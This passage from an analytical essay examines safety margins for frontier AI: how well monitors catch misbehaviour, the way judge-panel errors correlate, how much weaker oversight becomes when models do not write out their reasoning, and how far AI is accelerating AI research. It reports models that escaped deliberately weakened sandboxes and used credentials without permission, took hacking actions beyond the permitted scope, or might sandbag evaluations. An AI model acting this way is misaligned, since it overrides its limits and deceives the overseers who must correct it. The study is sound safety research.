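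This is probably the closest thing to a measured ratio of load to strength for AI oversight, with both in hours. But METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and it set each alarm threshold using about six innocent runs. It has also corrected some of its catch rates twice. It made little effort to get the best performance from the agents or the monitors, so better-prepared ones could change the trend.

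*The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no such trend on a narrower test. Nine models acting as safety monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score, and the more capable ones did not do detectably better, though a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. A 20-line program could achieve the best score. The more informative result is that the models almost exactly matched it once they were told what to compare, so they had been able to do the job but had not looked for the right thing.

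An overseer's performance depends on its computing budget as well as its instructions. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that a weak monitor became better at checking a strong agent when it had more computation, and that the benefit was greater when it could read the agent's reasoning. A general score is therefore of little use for judging an overseer without a description of the monitor's instructions, computing budget and access to information.

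A developer could also get a misleadingly favorable ratio if the overseen model did badly in the games on purpose, which would make it look easier to oversee than it is. This form of sandbagging becomes easier when a model recognizes that it is being tested.

### Counting reviews and reviewers

Simpler ratios avoid the need to rate anyone. A company could report the share of its agents' actions that someone reviews, or the number of reviewers per agent. Both have a true zero, and an auditor could check them from records. For randomly chosen reviews,

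chance of catching a harmful action = share reviewed × catch rate

If reviewers read 20 percent of actions and recognize 80 percent of the harmful ones they read, they catch 16 percent of all harmful actions. Reading every action would raise this to 80 percent, the most that increased coverage can achieve.

Companies now run too many agents for people to review every action. If 10,000 agents each take one action a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to judge an action, keeping up would take 5,000 people at any given time. AI reviewers make full coverage feasible, but the share reviewed is then always 100 percent, so only the catch rate distinguishes good oversight from bad.

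Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same harmful actions. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of harmful actions and a single alarm is enough to stop an action. If their misses are independent, two reviewers both miss 1 percent. But suppose 5 percent of harmful actions are of a kind no reviewer recognizes, and the reviewers miss the rest independently, with each still missing 10 percent in total. Two reviewers then both miss about 5.3 percent, and adding more can't bring that below 5 percent.

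| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

With the blind spot, the third through tenth reviewers catch almost nothing new, but they add false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent actions, and these errors are independent, ten reviewers together flag about 40 percent of those actions.

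The correlation between any two reviewers' misses in this example is 0.47, which is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. Three leading judges from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correction for repeated runs of a test scenario also applies to panels: n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. The three leading judges were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two kinds of prompt each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5.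 As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so when ρ is 0.56, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two. The formula estimates how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how accurate it is.

A panel can even perform worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

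The problem seems to grow with capability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models improved, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the highest correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using several suppliers may not help much, because among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

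Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than that of three leading judges from different companies (93.3 percent). Adding weaker judges can reduce the errors that panel members share while increasing the errors they make individually.

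A company cannot find a blind spot that all its judges share by looking for disagreement, because an error that every judge makes changes the panel's verdict without causing any dispute (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026). Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure each one's accuracy and identify the mistakes they share. A developer who wanted to use reviewers per agent as a safety factor would need such a test to know how many of its reviewers were effectively independent.

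### Declining visibility of model reasoning

An overseer's strength also depends on what it can see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors do far worse when they see only a model's actions and final outputs. In METR's experiment, monitors on average caught GPT-5 in 80 percent of its successful side tasks when they could read its reasoning and in 52 percent when they could not. The odds of detection fell from 4 to 1 to roughly even, a loss of about 230 Elo points, although neither the agent nor the monitors had changed. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning.

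Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), AISI's December technical report, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One such property is models' need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was an estimated 6 minutes.

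This is a sharp break from the earlier trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks and found that the length of the tasks the models could do without written reasoning had doubled about once a year since 2019. That length reached roughly 3 minutes with GPT-5.5 and was projected to reach about 25 minutes by 2030. At that rate, going from 6 to 40 minutes would take nearly three years. AISI's figure covers only mathematics, so the two series are not strictly comparable, but a safety margin based on the slower trend would have been far too optimistic.

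OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what their written reasoning contains. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By December AISI had found that recent models controlled it better when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long stretches of text. AISI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

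An unchanged monitor therefore gets weaker as the models it checks improve, even if its task stays the same. Total risk doesn't necessarily rise, however. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, observes that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The rate of uncaught misbehavior is the rate of misbehavior times the share that monitors miss. If that share rises from 20 to 48 percent, as it did in METR's experiment when monitors could no longer see GPT-5's reasoning, a model is still safer overall if it misbehaves less than about 42 percent as often. But a developer needs good monitoring, or some other reliable evidence, to show that misbehavior has become that rare.

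Developers can recover some of the lost strength by using more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor, though it needs more computation to do the same work. Two systems with the same capability can thus differ in how well a given overseer can check them, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason to choose the one that is cheaper to run.

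## Limits on the speed of AI-driven AI research

Monitors, tests and safeguards have to keep up with new models, which gets harder when AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold based on the ratio of the current rate of research to the earlier rate, set at two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that makes developers wait a number of days before they use a new model to help build the next one.

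### The speed-up factor

The ratio is easy to write down:

speed-up factor = current rate of progress ÷ rate in a reference period

If models used to gain 15 points a year on the index and now gain 30, the factor is 2, and one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Unlike the index scores, the factor doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary zero and unit, because both cancel out in a ratio of two rates. Adding 50 to every score, or multiplying every score by the same number, would leave the factor at 2.

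Judging whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal steps. Suppose a model's time horizon grows from 1 hour to 2 hours in one year and from 2 hours to 4 in the next. Progress was twice as fast in the second year if we count hours gained, but equally fast in both years if we count doublings.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its policy. It applied if effective compute grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

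In Cotra's paraphrase, the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The change of reference period could determine whether a company falls just short of a doubling in the pace of progress or far exceeds it. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90 percent around April 2024. If progress has since sped up by another 90 percent, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the current pace is 1.9 times the pace of 2024 and 2025 but 3.6 times the pace before that. This comparison is rough because the two indices differ and the original threshold counted effective compute.

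In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold on expected progress.

### METR's assessment

METR had published the most detailed outside evidence five days earlier. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

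METR compared the growth of Anthropic's capabilities index, AECI, since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The results depend on which models and methods go into the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
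| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the total speed-up is 1.9-fold, 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

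Including unreleased models changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces it from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. He points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace. An outsider relying on released models would therefore detect an acceleration late.

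Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave Anthropic in control of the evidence about its own speed. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

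A small change in an estimate can decide whether AI is judged to have doubled the speed of research. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

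No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. If the error in METR's index estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 implies a 40 to 55 percent chance that the true factor is above 2. The benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated, and they cover well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

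### Progress, labor and lines of code

A company can report much larger speed-ups than METR did without contradicting METR's result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship 8 times as much code as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

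Cotra works in the other direction, from overall progress to the labor behind it. In Anthropic's figures for 2018 to 2024, training compute accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale and better methods for the other 60. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve

(2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast

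which falls within Cotra's own range of 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, in the sense that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, then labor has to speed up by the square of 2.7, or about 7. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labor has to keep growing merely to hold the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at roughly 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

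A regulator who set a limit of 2 would therefore have to specify which quantity must not double. On Cotra's assumptions, a limit on the speed of labor would give more warning, because it would take effect long before progress doubled. But it would depend on surveys of how productive people feel or on proxies such as lines of code, which a company can easily inflate.

### Google DeepMind's different finding

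Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the safety report for a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) gives some of the evidence. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of the production code, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

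However, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. They could also both be true if AI labor is making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. A speed-up factor of 1 would then conceal a heavy dependence on AI, because the factor measures how fast models improve, and a company can hand over most of its research to AI without changing that rate.

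### Amodei's waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles, one of which is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Amodei is convinced that developers now need to slow down, but he rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes that developers can build it safely.

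Such a limit must distinguish acceptable uses of AI in research from dangerous ones. AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, and nobody proposes to ban that. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei considers dangerous and possible in the near future. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend this period substantially.

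Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

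He presents the 60 to 90 days as an initial setting, and his reasons concern the wait's purpose. He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away. In an earlier essay on the subject, he named a larger goal of gaining an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

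The length of a wait in days is easier to verify than a model's capability. An auditor with access to a company's computer logs could check when training ended and when staff first used the model for research. Someone would still have to judge which models are significantly more capable and which research is meant to improve capabilities. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait.

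### How much progress fits into a fixed wait

A wait of 60 days is always 60 days long, but the amount of progress it contains depends on the speed-up factor. Suppose that a dangerous ability lies 120 days of progress beyond the newest model, measured at the old pace. While the new model waits, researchers continue with older ones. If D is the distance to the dangerous ability in days at the old pace, s is the speed-up factor and W is the wait, then

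safety factor = time until danger ÷ wait = D ÷ (s × W)

The fifth column of the table assumes that effective compute grows 35-fold a year at the old pace.

| Speed-up factor | Old-pace progress in 14 days | In 60 days | In 90 days | Growth in effective compute in 60 days | Safety factor of a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | 1.8-fold | 2 |
| 2 | 28 days | 120 days | 180 days | 3.2-fold | 1 |
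| 4 | 56 days | 240 days | 360 days | 10-fold | 0.5 |

At the old pace, reviewers finish 60 days before the dangerous ability arrives. If progress is twice as fast, the ability arrives on the day the wait ends, and if progress is four times as fast, it arrives halfway through the wait. At four times the old pace, effective compute would grow tenfold during a single wait, which is more than Anthropic's original sixfold buffer. Reviewers may also work faster with help from AI, and Anthropic's rule does not prevent them from using the new model for safety research, but this helps only if they can trust the model they are reviewing.

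The same wait before researchers can use a new model slows research more when progress is faster. At the original pace, a model that finished training 60 days ago is 60 days of progress behind the newest one. If progress is four times as fast, it is behind by what would have been 240 days of progress at the original pace, so researchers are working with much weaker help than they could have had. Amodei's control rod works this way, holding back a fast process more than a slow one. People have tried to calculate how much total delay it produces.

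### What the waits would achieve

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the response of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and has also proposed caps on research compute. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but finds these too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's forecasting model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. The figures from both analyses are medians or single estimates with wide uncertainty:

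| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delay to the later milestones exceeds the wait because slower research postpones the next model, which postpones the one after it. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for. Both analyses rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also made the generous assumption that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, so a law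 that covered only significantly more capable models would cause less delay.

By this estimate, a 60-day wait produces 126 days of delay, well short of Amodei's goal of one to two years. If each day of waiting kept producing about 2.1 days of delay, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

The six-week pretraining delay has an even smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods.

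In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to the whole approach. He compares developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström initially read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop. He optimistically assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

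Lifland agrees that slowing down is not enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he concludes that such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei's plan also includes coordination with China, but Lifland reads the new essay as suggesting that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

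Their disagreement is mostly about how much time safety research needs. If developers could fix the main problems with a few extra months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would provide much of the time needed. If fixing them takes a decade, the wait is mainly useful as practice, a benefit Lifland says even the 14-day version would have. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the time needed, so nobody can say how long a wait must be to include a safety margin.

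### Adaptation buffers

A delay can also protect people outside the company. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. The first model with a new ability is usually expensive to build, so only a few companies have one. As costs fall, many more people can build or run one. Toner argued that trying to stop this spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls, and that governments should use the interval to strengthen defenses, for example by fixing vulnerable software or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

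The length of the buffer depends on how fast the cost falls:

buffer in years = ln(first cost ÷ widely affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and the ability becomes widely available once the cost falls to $1 million. If better algorithms cut the cost sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the buffer lasts 31 months. It shrinks to 15 months if algorithms improve twice as fast and to less than 8 months if they improve four times as fast. Defenders may speed up too, but faster AI research will not make a hospital replace old software or a legislature pass a law four times as fast.

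The buffer can also end early if a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, because others then get the ability without paying to train a model. Defenders can't start preparing until they know the ability exists, so if a developer uses a new model internally for six months before announcing it, everyone else loses six months of the buffer.

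## How the candidate quantities compare, and whether risk rises with any of them

Developers, regulators and researchers have used or proposed at least seven quantities as a basis for safety margins. The table compares each with the five requirements for a safety factor.

| Quantity | Load and strength in one unit | Failure point | Risk monotone | Meaningful scale | Hard to distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
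| Effective compute below a capability threshold | Yes | Unknown | No | Ratios | Partly |
| Test scores | Yes | Unknown | No | Ratios of hours, differences in index points | Partly |
| Training compute | Yes | Lower bound only | No | Ratios | Mostly |
| Pretraining loss | No | Unknown | No | Differences | No |
| Estimated risk | Yes | People choose it | Yes, if the estimate is right | Ratios | No |
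| Oversight gap | Yes | Observable in simulated games | Not always | Differences that convert to odds | Partly |
| Speed-up factor | Only with a wait in days | Unknown | No | Ratios | No |

The failure-point column matters most in this comparison, because AI developers usually don't know even roughly where harm begins. For example, Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but asked how high the number would have to be to cross it, and called such judgments "a function of vibes". A threshold of 16 days would leave almost no margin, while a threshold of 150 days would mean a safety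 factor of 10.

Estimated risk appears to do best, but it depends entirely on an estimate that the developer makes about its own product.

An advantage of the oversight gap is that a developer can safely test it to failure. In a simulated game, the developer can widen the gap until oversight fails and record where that happened, much as a bolt maker loads a bolt until it breaks. The result holds only for the kinds of attack in the game, and the games so far have been crude.

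### One value, very different risks

Critics of numerical limits mostly object that risk doesn't reliably rise with the measured quantity, which is the property listed in the monotone column. Two systems with the same value can differ greatly in risk, and a system whose value is treated as more dangerous can be the safer one.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, so they have identical values on most of these measures, including training compute, loss and underlying abilities. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Someone planning a cyberattack would get much more help from Mythos than from Fable.

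The same model can behave differently each time it takes the same test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope, affecting real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs. This variation doesn't by itself rule out a safety factor, because steel beams of one grade vary too and engineers can work with a failure rate. But 43 runs are only enough to place the rate between about 11 and 35 percent.

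The best example of a more capable model behaving more safely comes from Anthropic's tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39 percent of scenarios, while the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 is also better at hacking. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, the version between them, in searches for software flaws. A capability limit set between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would therefore have blocked Mythos 5.2 but allowed Mythos 5, which broke the sandbox's rules over 12 times as often.

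*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind, which Anthropic now runs on new models before release. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives more details. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. In each scenario, the model gets a routine maintenance task, and something outside the sandbox, such as a password file, would help it finish. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never authorize the model to leave. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first so that an escape can't harm anything real.

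Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and misaligned use, which means using it without any reasonable claim to permission. The 39 and 3.1 percent figures probably describe use in general. Misaligned use fell from 25.8 percent for Mythos 5 to 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6 and 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios.

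Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better, and it warns that the rates are not probabilities for real use. Mythos 5.2 may also not be safer overall. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models can take more serious actions once outside the sandbox. If an escape by Mythos 5.2 did 13 times as much damage as one by Mythos 5, the expected harm would be about the same. Siren also doesn't cover misuse, and a model that finds more software flaws is more useful to criminals however well it behaves in a sandbox. The risk from the model's own conduct may have fallen while the risk from its users rose, so anyone who proposes a limit has to specify which risk it is meant to control.

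Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a separate Anthropic audit in which awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the model's transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. If the same share applied to the sandbox tests and every lapse came from the other 57 percent of scenarios, the lapse rate in those scenarios would be 3.1 ÷ 0.57, or 5.4 percent. This rough upper limit is still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. But AISI found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation 96 percent of the time. If all the lapses came from the remaining 4 percent, the rate there would be 78 percent, twice that of Mythos 5. This extreme case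 is unlikely, because a model behaving well for the testers would presumably not have kept reaching outside the sandbox.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They would object to most of the table, because nearly all of its rows describe a model. They also call the 10^26 compute threshold rather arbitrary.

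Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, while the harm is in the linked web page, which the model writing the email never sees. The model would therefore have to refuse to write any emails in order to refuse phishing emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask about is general laboratory technique, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in email filters, and that testers should look for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

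They limit the argument to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreeing with much of this but objecting to the blanket statement. Cullen argued that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that developers have to judge which is which. A commenter on the original essay suggested that people still expect safety from the model because companies promise human-level AI, and it is hard to describe a model as that smart but unable to tell what someone is using it for.

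Siren allows a rough comparison of the two views, though only for misbehavior by the model, not misuse. Replacing Mythos 5 with one of the newest models in the same surroundings cut misaligned use by a factor of 16 to 43. 杨 reports that Anthropic also kept the models fixed and added a system prompt explaining the sandbox and its rules, a tool for reporting security holes, and an automatic check on each action. With all three in place, the rate fell from 25.8 to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5, a factor of about 260, and to zero for the other five models. Safety in this test depended heavily on both the model and its surroundings, and a limit based on the model alone would have missed the larger effect.

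That doesn't rule out a safety factor. The same floor has an ample safety factor in a bedroom and an inadequate one in a warehouse, so engineers base the load on how the building will be used. An AI developer could calculate a margin for a particular model with particular tools, users and safeguards. The margin would no longer be valid once any of these changed, which might happen every few weeks for a widely used model.

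### Byrnes on reliability beyond the test conditions

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2026 that high-reliability engineering requires a specification and an understanding of how the system will behave outside test conditions, and that nobody has either for advanced AI. He had worked for six years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built a sensor that had to work inside the Sun's corona. They knew exactly what it should do, which was to report one measurement at fixed intervals with limited noise and drift. They could not test it in the corona, so they had to understand the physics well enough to predict how it would behave there. They also ran many tests on the ground and compared the results with their predictions, because a mismatch would mean they had overlooked something.

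Byrnes contrasts this with an AI that could found an innovative company and run it for years on its own. Nobody can write down what such an AI should do on a given day, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. Its owners could list what it must not do, such as break the law. But they would need good reason to believe that it would obey in situations unlike any they had tested, and nobody knows how to establish that. Developers can safely test an AI only where it has little power to do harm, so they can't safely test it under the conditions that matter most.

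He doesn't think gradual progress solves this. Suppose people worry that a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. It doesn't help to set off a bomb one-tenth as large, see that the atmosphere didn't ignite, and then try one twice that size. The same reasoning counts against any AI safety factor that relies on the absence of accidents at lower values.

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, 1946) calculated how much energy fusion could release in very hot air and how much the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger. Dividing the losses by the gains gives a real safety factor for an explosion that nobody had set off, which is better than relying on tests of larger and larger bombs. The factor was credible because physicists understood both processes, and no theory of AI misbehavior comes close to that level of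 understanding.

Some commenters on Byrnes's argument thought he was asking too much of engineering. One proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99 percent success rate in a single response to certain kinds of hacks. Such reliability would be useful in the way that reliable brakes are, even though brakes don't solve every traffic problem. Another suggested a separate switch that cuts the power to a data center, which engineers could make dependable without understanding the AI inside. Byrnes answered that a car may be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but very unreliable in cold rain. He thinks language models are much better at repeating familiar tasks reliably than at coping with strange conditions.

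Both sides have a point, and they mostly address different claims. A power switch works under the same conditions in a test as in an emergency, so its test record is evidence of how it will perform in an emergency. But reliability on a narrow task means less than it seems to when an agent takes many steps. If each of 10,000 steps has an independent 99.99 percent chance of success, the whole job succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Raising this to 99 percent requires a failure rate of one in a million per step. A commenter who had worked on large computer systems added that, after about 99.9 percent, each further improvement costs far more than it seems worth.

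### A ceiling on the risk below the line

Risk doesn't rise steadily from one system to the next, as examples like Mythos 5 and 5.2 show. A limit can still work, provided every system below it is safe enough. Some systems above it may be safe too, and stopping those means losing their usefulness.

Let q(s) be the measured value for system s, with higher values in the direction called dangerous, and let R(s) be the system's risk as people use it. The worst-case ceiling is

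C(x) = the highest R(s) among all systems s with q(s) ≤ x

Raising x can add systems to this group but never removes any, so the highest risk in the group can't fall. The ceiling is therefore monotone by construction, even if the risk of individual systems jumps up and down. Suppose only four systems are possible:

| System | Measured value | Risk | Ceiling at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
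| B | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 40 | 9 | 9 |

System C has a more dangerous value than B but a lower risk. If people tolerate a risk of up to 7, a regulator can still put the limit just below 40, and every permitted system will be acceptable. A safety factor then has a clear meaning:

safety factor = highest value at which the ceiling is tolerable ÷ value of the current system

For system B this is just under 2.

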